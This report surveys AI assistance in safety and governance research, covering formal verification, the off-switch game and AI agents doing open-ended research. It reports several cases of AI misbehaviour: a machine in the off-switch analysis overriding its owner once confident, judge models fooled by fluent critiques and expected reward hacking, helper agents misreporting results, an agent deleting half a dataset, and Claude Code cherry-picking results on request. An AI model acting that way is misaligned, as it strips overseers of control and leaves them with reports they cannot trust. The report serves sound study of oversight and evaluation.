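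Two projects from the autumn of 2026 support this. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and its partner Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The property was simple to state. It requires that the compiled program finish normally, without a crash or a memory error, but a library can meet this standard and still compute the wrong answer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs built from the libraries, only for inputs under 64 megabytes, and that they concern a mathematical model of the chip and operating system.

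*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious project at Google DeepMind, in which a team of agents proved security properties of the code behind Signal, the encrypted messaging service. One of these properties is that somebody who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, and Lean checked them all. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor works, but reviewers have far less to check. The agents that wrote the proofs worked autonomously, but the one that wrote the specifications needed human guidance.

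Other teams divide the work in much the same way. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that most of the human labour in a cryptography project went into statements and definitions, which people reviewed over dozens of rounds. A full protocol can require them to audit a thousand lines of Lean, but the team still found this much easier than checking every argument in the original paper by hand. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Their employer sells help with that work, so they have an interest in saying so, but the Signal project fits their description.

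### When AI writes the specification too

An obvious next step is to let AI write the specifications as well. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) tested how far people can rely on the result, using simple programming exercises and Claude Opus 4.7. The programs are in Dafny, a language in which a programmer can attach a specification to a piece of code, stating what must be true of its output. Dafny's verifier then tries to prove that the output always meets the specification.

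Vempaty and colleagues first reproduced another team's method for generating verified programs. On a standard set of exercises, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, a statement of what must be true of the output, so the verifier had confirmed only basic properties, such as that the program eventually stops. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a definition in a separate specification. Vempaty and colleagues point out that a postcondition can be meaningful without such a reference, and that the original method never asked the model to write postconditions. They blame the practice of reporting a single "verified" percentage, which in this case gives almost no information about whether the programs do their job.

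They give an example of a specification that is present but too weak. The task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires the result to be zero or more. The verifier therefore accepts a program that always returns 0, even though the correct answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

In a second experiment they used their own system, in which one agent writes the specification, another the program and a third the proof. Each program needed a proof that it met a guarantee tied to the specification, and it also had to pass the examples given in the exercise. Even so, 11.5% of the verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of exercises and 14.8% on another. Most of these failures probably came from specifications that didn't capture the task, though some may have other causes.

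These exercises are far easier to specify than anything in agent foundations. Each task can be described in a few sentences, everybody agrees on what it means, and hidden tests can catch a bad specification. If AI-written definitions of such tasks are wrong more than one time in ten, definitions of "agent" or "honest" that nobody can test deserve at least as much suspicion. Newer models may well do better than Opus 4.7, but researchers could measure the improvement only on tasks that have tests.

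### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell introduced the off-switch game in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The game shows how the work in safety theory divides. In it, a machine is unsure of U, the value of an action to its owner. The machine can take the action, switch itself off (worth 0) or leave the decision to the owner, who knows U.

The main proof is short. Whatever U turns out to be, the larger of U and 0 is at least as big as U and at least as big as 0. The same must hold on average:

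average of max(U, 0) ≥ the larger of (average of U) and 0

The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the highest expected value the machine can get by deciding for itself. Waiting is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. If it is certain that the action is good, waiting gains nothing. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors therefore suggest that designers make machines uncertain about what people want.

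That result assumes an owner who never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that the action brings a gain G with probability p and otherwise a loss L, and that the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case. Then

value of acting = pG − (1 − p)L

value of waiting = (1 − e)pG − e(1 − p)L

If the gain and the loss are the same size, waiting beats acting exactly when e is less than 1 − p. Since 1 − p is the probability that the machine would do harm by acting, the machine lets the owner decide only if it thinks the owner is less likely to be wrong than it is. (Waiting must also beat switching off, which requires e to be less than p.)

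Here are four cases in which a good action is worth 10:

| Chance the action is good | Loss if it is bad | Owner's error rate | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Machine's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 0% | 2 | 6 | Wait |
| 60% | 10 | 10% | 2 | 5 | Wait |
| 95% | 10 | 10% | 9 | 8.5 | Act |
| 95% | 100 | 10% | 4.5 | 8.05 | Wait |

The owner is equally reliable in the second and third cases, but in the third the machine is more confident and stops waiting. In the fourth it waits again because a mistake would do so much harm. All of these numbers are the machine's own estimates. If the owner errs 1% of the time but the machine wrongly believes the rate is 10%, it will ignore the owner.

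The original paper also analysed owners who make mistakes. The philosopher Sven Neth goes further in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) and gives two reasons why a machine that is uncertain about people's preferences might still not defer to them. One is that it might not value learning. Waiting gives the machine free information about what the owner wants. A machine that maximises expected value never expects to lose by receiving it, but machines that decide in other ways might turn it down.

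As an extreme example, suppose a machine judges each option only by its best possible outcome. The best outcome is 10 whether it acts or waits, so it has no reason to wait, even for an owner who never makes mistakes. A machine that looked only at the worst outcome would switch itself off rather than wait for an owner who might make a mistake, which is safer but makes the machine useless.

Neth's other reason is that a value-learning machine might not be certain it would learn what people actually want. An owner can be misinformed, or agree to something under pressure. The error rate in the table is a simple version of this problem. A more realistic version would include a machine that can influence its owner's answer by talking to them.

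A proof checker could confirm the inequality, the condition on e and both extreme examples, and current models could very likely write all of these proofs without help. But the checker couldn't settle the disagreement between Neth and the original paper, because their mathematics doesn't conflict. They differ over what to assume about the machine, and a checker only tests whether conclusions follow from the assumptions.

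Nobody has shown that a language model fits either set of assumptions. A trained model may not have anything that works like an estimate of U, it may not weigh outcomes by their probability, and being switched off may not be worth exactly 0 if another copy carries on with the task. Experiments can help answer some of these questions, for instance by testing whether a model defers less as it becomes more confident. Researchers can use the theorem to decide what to test, but the evidence then comes from the experiment.

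A careless formal version could hide the disagreement. Somebody might define the value of waiting as the average of max(U, 0), since the main proof uses that formula. Lean would then accept a theorem that machines always do at least as well by waiting, whoever the owner is, because the definition would already assume a flawless owner. This is the same fault as in the specification that accepts 0 as the largest number in a list, but it is harder to notice because there are no test cases for deference.

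### What people in agent foundations report

People who do this research are much less enthusiastic about AI assistance than the record in mathematics would suggest. One researcher said in 2026 that their research partner tries to hand something to a language model about once a day. The models were most useful as an improved search engine, for finding existing results relevant to the problem. Occasionally they could complete a conceptually simple but technically dense proof by combining a few known facts. For anything new they were almost always useless, and produced relevant-sounding words that made no sense together.

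Somebody asked whether the newer models, Claude Fable and OpenAI's Sol, were any different. The questioner had noticed no significant change but had hardly tested them. The pair replied that it was too early to tell, though the new models were definitely better at what earlier ones already did fairly well. Even before Fable, Claude's coding tool had dramatically sped up the pair's programming, but they thought it had mediocre taste and wouldn't let it write research code unsupervised.

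These reports are informal testimony from two or three people, whose tasks may be unusual. They mostly concern models older than the then-unreleased OpenAI model behind the October manuscripts. Still, the reports and the mathematical results are easier to reconcile than they look.

One reason is that a company that publishes its successes gives a different impression of the same ability than a researcher who describes an ordinary week. OpenAI published results on about 9% of the problems it gave its model. A theorist who tried one problem a day with the same success rate would get something useful about every eleven days and fail on the others. This comparison is very rough, since nobody knows whether the pair's problems are easier or harder than OpenAI's.

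Most famous open problems in mathematics have a precise statement that mathematicians already agree on, but in agent foundations, finding the statement is often the larger part of the job. Researchers want to define what makes something an agent, or what it means for a system's goals to survive a change to the system, and they have several candidate definitions with no agreed way to choose between them. A model could prove every theorem it was given and still be little help at this stage.

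Lean's new kernel is an intermediate case. Claude wrote the program and proved it consistent, which is serious theoretical work. But Breitner supervised closely, and "consistent" already had an exact meaning, which Claude's proof took from the researcher Mario Carneiro's mathematical model of Lean. The pair's experience might be quite different if somebody had already done the equivalent of Carneiro's work for agents.

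The person who started the discussion had hoped that AI could search for insights as well as proofs, and explain them to skilled people. They had the impression that many in the field had turned to public warnings and politics because they expected theory to arrive too late. If AI cuts the time for a proof from months to days, that expectation may be worth reconsidering, but only for the parts of theory where proofs caused the delay.

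### Definitions in safety cases

Developers need definitions even if they never prove a theorem, because they have to explain why an AI system is safe to release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Developers might hope to turn more of that argument into proof with stronger AI mathematicians.

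*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows where proof might be used in a safety case. Its case for the safety of an AI system trained through debate rests on four claims: the system has become good at debating, good debating implies that it is mostly honest, it will not become significantly less honest in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. According to the sketch, this argument could become compelling if researchers solved several open problems.

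The second claim is the closest to a theorem. Researchers can describe debate as a game with exact rules and ask whether honesty is the best strategy, and AI could help a great deal with the proof. But to apply the result, researchers need a definition of honesty that fits what a real model does, including when it gives answers that are literally true but misleading. They also need to know that the people judging the debates behave roughly like the judge in the theorem. The first and third claims have to be supported by measurement. The fourth depends on what the system is for and how much harm an error could do, and a proof about debate can't establish either.

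A more sceptical argument comes from work on embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Classical theory often treats an agent as separate from its environment. The standard example is *AIXI*, a mathematical ideal of a perfect learner. But a deployed language model can affect the people who supervise it, the data its successors learn from and the computers it runs on. *Embedded agency as a lens on llm systems* starts from this point to argue that strong assurances are doubtful for a system not built to be formally verified. Even if such assurances are possible, the essay doubts that they will come in time.

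The Signal project weakens one part of that argument. Its agents proved properties of the existing code without changing it, so a program's designers no longer need to plan for verification from the start. People can in principle prove things about a language model too, because it is also an exact mathematical object, a very long list of numbers and a rule for computing with them. But Signal's designers knew what the code was meant to guarantee, including which messages a thief with particular keys should be unable to read. Nobody can yet write a comparable statement about a language model's weights that means "this model will not deceive its users", and faster provers can't help prove it until somebody does.

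### Whether the difficulty moves to choosing what to prove

This evidence suggests that most of the work lies in formulating the statements to be proved. In every software project described here, people or specially guided agents spent their effort on the statements, while the proofs came to require little. In the off-switch game, the proofs were never the hard part. This fits Carlsmith's view that the main contribution of mathematical work on alignment is often its definitions.

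But when proofs take little effort, they can also help people choose better definitions. Mathematicians often discover that a definition is wrong when it has an absurd consequence. A theorist with a new definition of deference could ask an AI to derive dozens of consequences overnight and to look for machines that meet the definition but plainly don't defer. In the off-switch game, this search should quickly find the confident machine in the third row of the table. The theorist would then have to decide whether that machine shows a flaw in the definition or whether it is right to act. Tolmach and Klaus describe a similar benefit in software, where writing a formal version forces people and models to state their assumptions, and often reveals bugs before anybody proves anything.

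This gives theory something like an experimental loop, with counterexamples in place of scores. It should make bad definitions much faster to reject. It is less useful for accepting good ones, because a definition can pass every test people think to run and still miss the feature of real systems that matters. That may be harmless in mathematics, where a definition can be interesting without describing anything real. But if a company relied on such a definition in a safety case, its proof could be correct without showing that the system is safe.

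More theorems could also make the choice harder. If agents produced thousands of correct results about idealised machines, people would have to work out which ones applied to any system they planned to build. Lean's checks wouldn't narrow the list, since every result would have passed them. Mistakes would be easier to locate than in an ordinary research report, because they could only be in the statements and assumptions. At Signal's ratio, though, a million lines of proof would leave about 4,000 lines for people to read and understand.

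The strongest sign that AI had taken over theoretical safety research would be an AI-proposed definition that theorists preferred to their own and that correctly predicted how real systems behave. The researchers who described their work with AI in 2026 reported no such definition, though they had barely begun to test the newest models.

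## How well AI judges arguments and carries out open-ended research

Much of the safety research that experiments and proofs can't settle requires weighing arguments, for example to decide whether one definition of an agent is better than another. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested how well AI does this. Some compared models' assessments of arguments with experts' assessments, while others gave AI agents whole research projects and asked experts to review the resulting papers.

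### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) combines three tests into one score. The team works at Anthropic and at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Conceptual reasoning, as they use the term, is the kind of thinking required for what Carlsmith calls conceptual research. Cooper says safety work involves a lot of it because much of the work is about AIs more capable than any person, for which there is no obvious comparison, and because people may have to get some of the work right the first time.

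| Test | Share of the index | What the model does | Items that count | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Rates arguments against a position | 1,461 arguments | 85 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | Gives probabilities and preferences that ought to fit together | 567 constraints | 100 |
| DTBench | 20% | Answers multiple-choice questions on decision theory | 407 questions | About 100 |

LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) tests how well a model's ratings of arguments match those of experts. The team collected 560 texts that take a position on subjects such as decision theory, philosophy and AI risk, along with arguments against them, and experts gave these arguments 2,140 ratings in all. The test uses ratings of arguments rather than verdicts on who is right because philosophers who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true, for example, can often still agree that a particular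 objection to it is a good one.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, give an example from an earlier version. The position is that facts alone can prove a moral conclusion. The argument for it is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this objection 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, which is a fact whether or not she is right. Another critic objects that the second premise makes a moral claim if some of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are about what people ought to do. The experts gave this objection 0.95, 1 and 1.

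Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the bad objection a score of 0.9. It described the first premise as "grammatically descriptive", which is why the objection fails, but still praised the objection. This was one of its largest mistakes on the dataset. Cooper and her co-authors thought it was fairly typical of how models went wrong, which was to reach a conclusion without much reasoning.

According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. A model gets 100 if its ratings rise and fall exactly in step with the experts'. Rating every argument 0.1 too high would not lower the score, but rating the first of Aunt Dahlia's critics above the second would. Even an ideal judge would probably score only about 85, because the experts' ratings contain some noise.

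ACCoRD tests whether a model's opinions are consistent. Suppose one copy of a model puts the probability of superhuman AI by 2040 at 40%, and another copy puts the probability of superhuman AI by 2040 *and* a world treaty to control it at 50%. These answers are inconsistent, because A must be at least as probable as A and B together. The example is invented, but Cooper and colleagues use the same rule to illustrate the test. A model that never breaks such rules scores 100. AI wrote almost 14,000 of these constraints, of 18 types, but only the 567 that the researchers checked themselves count towards the index.

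Consistency is a much lower standard than good judgement. A model that assigns 99% probability to a false claim and 1% to its opposite is consistent. But a model that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere, so researchers can find faults by checking for contradictions, even when nobody knows the right answer.

DTBench's questions are about situations in which an agent's choice reveals what similar agents will do. In an invented example, two identical copies of a model are in separate rooms. Each can keep $1 or send the other copy $3, and because they are identical, they will choose the same. Evidential decision theory treats a copy's choice as evidence of what the other does, so it recommends sending, which leaves each copy with $3 instead of $1. Causal decision theory counts only a choice's effects. It recommends keeping, because sending can't change what the other copy does and keeping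 always leaves the chooser $1 better off.

A question about which theory recommends sending has a right answer, even though philosophers disagree about which theory to follow. According to Epoch AI, DTBench has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, and random guessing would get 40% of them right. Another 130 questions ask about a model's own attitudes and don't count towards the score.

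### The scores

As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, at 73.6 ± 2.1. Cooper and colleagues estimate the ceiling at about 91, which follows from the weights and ceilings in the table. Claude Fable 5 scored lower than Opus 5 on the index, though it does better on many other benchmarks. It answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, so that test leaves little room to measure further improvement.

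The overall score slightly understates the remaining gap. If Opus 5 also got 98% on DTBench, that is about 97 on a scale where guessing scores 0, and it contributes about 19 of the 73.6 points. The other two tests, which are harder, must then average about 68 against a ceiling of about 89, so the best model of August was roughly 21 points short on them.

Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of flattening. Cooper and colleagues extend this trend to loosely estimate that models will start to reach LMCA's ceiling around August 2027, but they are very uncertain about ACCoRD. If the trend has held since August, the newest models are somewhat closer.

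AI has also improved steadily at most other things over the same period. Epoch AI reports that its general index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The two indexes use different scales, so these figures don't show whether conceptual reasoning is catching up with mathematics and programming, but it seems to be improving along with them.

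### Agreement with a few experts

LMCA depends heavily on one person. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, and since there are only 2,140 ratings, at least 782 of the arguments, more than half, have just one rating. A model could raise its score by learning Cooper's opinions, and it would lose points for being right where Cooper was wrong. Near the ceiling, scores can't be used to distinguish a model that has become better than the experts from one that is making new mistakes.

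The team has checked how far other experts agree. In the 2025 study, four people independently rated 52 arguments, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours discussing their differences. Before the discussion, their ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5, the best model the team tested, differed by 0.17. The comparison slightly favours the people, since their own ratings went into the average, but it suggests they were responding to something in the arguments that the model partly missed.

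Most disagreements arose because raters read a text differently. Some raters held opposite views on whether a critic's conclusion was correct but agreed closely on how strong the criticism was, which is good evidence for the idea behind LMCA. Three large disagreements remained after the discussion, including one about how convincing a thought experiment was. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. Four of the six raters built the dataset, so their agreement doesn't rule out a mistake common in their field.

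A model could also score well without following the arguments. In the 2025 version, AI-written critiques were mostly weak and the researchers' long critiques were almost always strong, so a judge could do well by recognising who wrote each one.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an experiment that bears on this. The experiment used Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. One test set contained 58 AI-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The untrained model gave 29% of them at least 0.9. It did this to only 10% of equally bad critiques by people, so it may have been impressed by fluent, confident prose. (The researchers had also chosen some of the AI-written critiques with the help of AI judges, which may have left them with unusually deceptive ones.)

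After training on a few hundred expert ratings, the model gave none of the bad critiques such a high score. Training closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, averaged over five ways of dividing the data. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model hadn't just memorised phrases. It could still be using another cue that survives rewording.

This is encouraging for Leike's proposal to write rubrics for work that has no score. A small team can collect a few hundred careful ratings, and a trained judge could then grade thousands of arguments. But the judge's weaknesses matter much more once a model learns to write arguments that the judge rates highly. The researchers expect reward hacking to be a major challenge. It occurred in Google DeepMind's debate experiments on mathematics problems, where people could at least tell from the correct answers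 that the judge had been misled.

### Writing arguments

The index currently tests how well models judge arguments, but not how well they make them. To test the making of arguments, Cooper and colleagues can ask one model for a new argument against a position, then show a second model the existing arguments and their ratings and have it rate the new one. They find the second model's ratings fairly accurate and hope to add such a test to the index.

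The evidence from academic philosophy is much less controlled. Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, notes that peer-reviewed journals have published AI-written articles and that AI-generated submissions have flooded some journals. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, describes many of the submissions as dubious in quality, but expects AI systems to eventually drive a significant part of philosophical research.

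A published article is weaker evidence of ability when there are so many submissions. If reviewers accept 10% of poor papers, somebody who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. A contest with known entrants is easier to interpret. The philosophers Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell have organised one for AI-written philosophy. Weinberg (2026) reports in *A Request from an AI* that even autonomous agents may enter if a named person handles the submission.

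Writing an essay is still a small part of research. Running a research programme also involves choosing a question, deciding what evidence would answer it, noticing when an approach has failed and thinking of another.

### Six days on an open question

To test these skills, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers in training or found them online. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a NeurIPS submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the researchers without seeing what they did.

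One of the questions, from safety research at AISI, was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's weights. The other, from the University of Toronto, concerned models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical or financial records. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the data they were trained on. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy fell, but not when the changes in the data were harmless.

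Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had a $3,000 budget for model use, six days to work (including a one-day extension), and access to GPUs and the open web. It could start other agents to help, and an AI reviewer read its drafts. The human researchers fixed a software bug and, at the end, asked for clearer writing, but gave no advice about the research questions.

The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personality got a 2 and the one on tables got a 1. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand".

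The agents were technically capable. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve collaborators, eleven of whom answered a question about whether the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Nine expected this to happen, but it didn't happen to any of the agents. The reviewers also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

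The agents ran into trouble when those ideas didn't work. The agent working on personality had planned to spend about 42 hours comparing methods, but settled on one after five hours. The agent working on tables considered six approaches and dismissed them all within 14 hours, using small or artificial datasets. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of looking for a fundamentally different approach, it wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal workings gave no advantage in building the alarm. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, objected that a few failed attempts don't show that every attempt would fail.

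The AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults. For instance, they pointed out that the agent had picked its personality traits by hand and that six failed statistics couldn't prove a general claim. The agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance. But the reviews listed serious criticisms alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated both much alike. They responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims until the papers were honest but had little substance. When one outside reviewing tool gave a much more favorable review than the others, both agents gave it too much weight.

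The experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would recognise a good paper, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right about both. Kirgis and colleagues think AI may already be able to recognise good research and only need to learn how to produce it, in which case a reliable AI judge could train better AI researchers.

The agents also used their time badly. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, though they could check it at any time and had instructions to use it. Both also exceeded the page limit, for which NeurIPS could have rejected the papers without review. However, Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. This is a better record than agents had when they optimised a score in the weak-to-strong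 experiment, perhaps because they had less to gain by cheating here.

### How much the two rejections prove

The obvious weakness is the sample of only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Several members of the core team also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The team published the reviews and recruited colleagues with other views. Those colleagues still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had settled on a conclusion too early and stuck to it.

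No person attempted the same task in six days. The original authors had months, and few researchers could write a good conference paper in a week. But the reviewers mainly criticized the choice of data and the reasoning, and the agents stopped with time and money left. More time would probably have helped a human researcher more than it would have helped these agents.

The software around the model may also have limited its performance. A reader of *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), a summary of the study, suggested that keeping track of time and deciding when work is good enough depend on that software as well as on the model. After some pilot runs, the team had tried to improve the software by asking Claude Fable 5 to rewrite the agent's instructions, but Claude made sweeping changes based on a single run and didn't solve the main problems.

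The team also repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending all $3,000 in just over two days, which left too little for a proper test of its best idea. It did find a real dataset, which was a clear improvement, but its paper still made no new contribution. The failures therefore don't seem to come from one company's model or software. Stronger models have appeared since. The team couldn't test Fable 5 as a researcher because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

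Claude Opus 4.8 also ran the agents that beat 28 human researchers' ideas in the study by Chen and colleagues. The two studies differ in many ways, but the most important is probably that Chen's agents got a score after every attempt. A score shows when a method isn't working, so an agent can try something else without having to judge how serious a reviewer's criticism is.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had noticed the same contrast a few months earlier. Its *Frontier Risk Report* for February to March 2026, which Cooper and colleagues quote, has a section headed "Agents had significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts". The report also describes agents as exceptionally strong on "hill-climbable" problems, where they can try many approaches with little effort and easily check whether each one helps. METR based this second finding on public anecdotes as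 well as its own tests, so the evidence is weaker than a controlled comparison, but the later experiments fit the finding well.

Both questions in the shadow evaluation involved ordinary empirical projects, not conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense. Under Carlsmith's plan, this is the kind of work that would be handed over to AI first. As of August 2026, agents could carry out the experiments in such a project but couldn't manage the project as a whole.

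### Forecasting

Forecasting also tests judgement. A forecaster has to weigh incomplete and conflicting evidence, as in much conceptual research, but researchers can later score the forecast against what happened instead of relying on an expert's opinion of the reasoning.

A good record in forecasting contests is evidence of judgement, because a forecaster, human or AI, has to decide which news matters, how much to trust it and how far the forecast should depart from what usually happens. If judgement were a single skill, people could reasonably expect an AI that matched professional forecasters to be good at safety strategy too.

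But contest questions have to resolve within months, which makes them easier in several ways. A forecaster asked whether a central bank will raise interest rates by September can draw on many past examples, and "nothing much will change" is often a good first guess. There is no close precedent for how governments will respond to an AI more capable than any person. A forecaster would also have to work out which possibilities matter, which the writer of a contest question has already done.

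Long-range forecasts are also much harder to grade. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance to events that happen 10% of the time, and another gives 10% to events that happen 20% of the time. Over 50 independent questions, about five events will happen for the first forecaster and ten for the second. Chance usually moves these numbers by two or three, so 50 questions are normally enough to tell the two forecasters apart, and a season of short-range questions can supply that many. But whether a particular safety strategy prevents a catastrophe is a single question that may take years to resolve, and a forecaster who said 10% could be badly wrong without anyone being able to show it.

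Forecasting questions about the next few months also give AI companies abundant training data, because each one eventually gets an answer. This makes short-range forecasting closer to work that can be scored than to conceptual research, and AI could become very good at it without getting much better at judging safety strategy. Carlsmith suggests training a model only on old material and asking it about later decades. That would be a fairer test of long-range judgement, though it would cover only the kinds of change that have already happened.

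### How far apart scored and unscored work are

How far AI falls short of experts depends on how much of a project people hand over. The best models are useful for judging someone else's argument but are still noticeably worse than careful experts, though they could match them during 2027 if the trend continues. Experts clearly rejected the work that the agents of August 2026 produced on open research questions, while similar agents given a score to improve were beating human researchers' ideas. Nobody has a comparable test for a whole research programme on safety strategy.

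It is much harder to say how fast the last two are improving. The index has almost two years of scores, but the main runs of the shadow evaluation all took place at one time. The pilot runs used the same model without extended reasoning and produced worse papers, so more reasoning helps. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more questions. Until they do, there is little evidence either that the gap will last for years or that it will close by next summer.

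The part that AI can't yet do will increasingly determine how fast safety research moves. Kapoor and Narayanan point to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about what happens when only part of a job gets faster. If scored work takes up half the time in a research project and agents make it 100 times as fast, the whole project is only about twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. Even if scored work took up 90% of the time, the project would be only about nine times as fast. Doubling the speed of the remaining 10% would then help far more than making the scored work even faster.

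## What limits AI assistance in governance research

Governance research includes a lot of work that nobody can score, such as judging how companies would respond to a law. But it also includes a lot of reading, statistics and writing, which agents already do well. Suppose a government asks a small team to design a rule requiring an outside audit before an AI company releases a new model. The team has to gather existing laws and documents, analyse data on audits in other industries, interview regulators and company staff, judge what each version of the rule would do, draft the text, and get the people who can adopt it to agree.

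An AI may fail at these tasks because it reasons badly, lacks information, has had too little feedback to learn from, or has no authority to act. Roughly, the limits in late 2026 look like this:

| Task | Main limit on AI | Would a better model remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering laws and documents | Careless reasoning about sources; missing information where documents are confidential | Only for public documents |
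| Analysing data | Reasoning, when interpreting results; missing information where data are private | Only the reasoning |
| Interviewing officials | Missing information that people share only with someone they trust | Partly |
| Judging what a rule would do | Slow or absent feedback | Partly |
| Drafting | Reasoning, mainly about how people could exploit the wording | Probably |
| Winning agreement | Lack of authority | No |

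### Analysing data

Most of the evidence on AI and policy analysis comes from social science, whose methods governance researchers share. Brookings' *The train has left the station*, a commentary by social scientists who had begun to use coding agents, describes an agent that took under an hour to write a 20-page summary of how companies responded to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The summary came with charts, statistics and the files needed to repeat the analysis. On another occasion, an agent that was supposed to tidy some files deleted half the data, though it was recoverable.

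*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 221 tasks from 54 published papers. The agents had the original data and code. The study concludes that they are becoming reliable at carrying out established analyses, but it did not test whether they could choose a suitable method themselves.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked the same two agents to reproduce 72 figures from a 2014 study of immigration and support for social policy, with and without the original code. With the code, both agents matched every figure. With only a description of the methods, Claude Code got the direction and statistical significance right for 69% of the figures and Codex for 78%, but they almost never matched the exact numbers.

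Much of the gap came from choices that the 2014 study did not describe, such as how to treat people who gave no answer about their income. A more capable agent might guess these choices correctly a little more often, but the information was only in the code.

### When the client wants a particular answer

In their main experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues asked the agents whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already studied with the same data. Each agent worked on it 20 times. In each run it planned the analysis, wrote and ran the code, and wrote a conclusion, with no human help and no memory of earlier runs.

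The agents' methods varied a lot between runs. This matters because a government that consulted twenty AI analysts would in effect have consulted one if they all made the same choices. Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates and Codex 359, compared with 342 from a random sample of 20 human teams. No AI analysis matched a human one on all 174 choices the study compared. The agents varied less in which countries they included. Half of Claude Code's runs used the same 13 countries as the 2014 study, compared with a quarter of the human teams.

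Despite these differences, the agents' estimates were close to the human ones on most measures of support. The most common result for both people and agents was no clear effect.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with a prompt telling the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. The average estimates hardly moved, and the conclusions changed by no more than chance could explain. In a third version, they told the agents to try several defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. This had a large effect on one agent's conclusions:

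| Agent | Instruction | Estimates that clearly fit the hypothesis | Runs that concluded in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code | Select supporting results | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | Neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex | Select supporting results | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code mostly did this by not committing in advance to a rule for reaching a verdict. A careful plan might require at least four of six measures to show a clear negative effect before the hypothesis counts as supported. Two clear effects would then be too few, but without the rule an agent can describe them as support. Claude Code quoted a rule it had set in advance in half of its conclusions under the neutral instruction, but in only 2 of 20 when it was looking for support.

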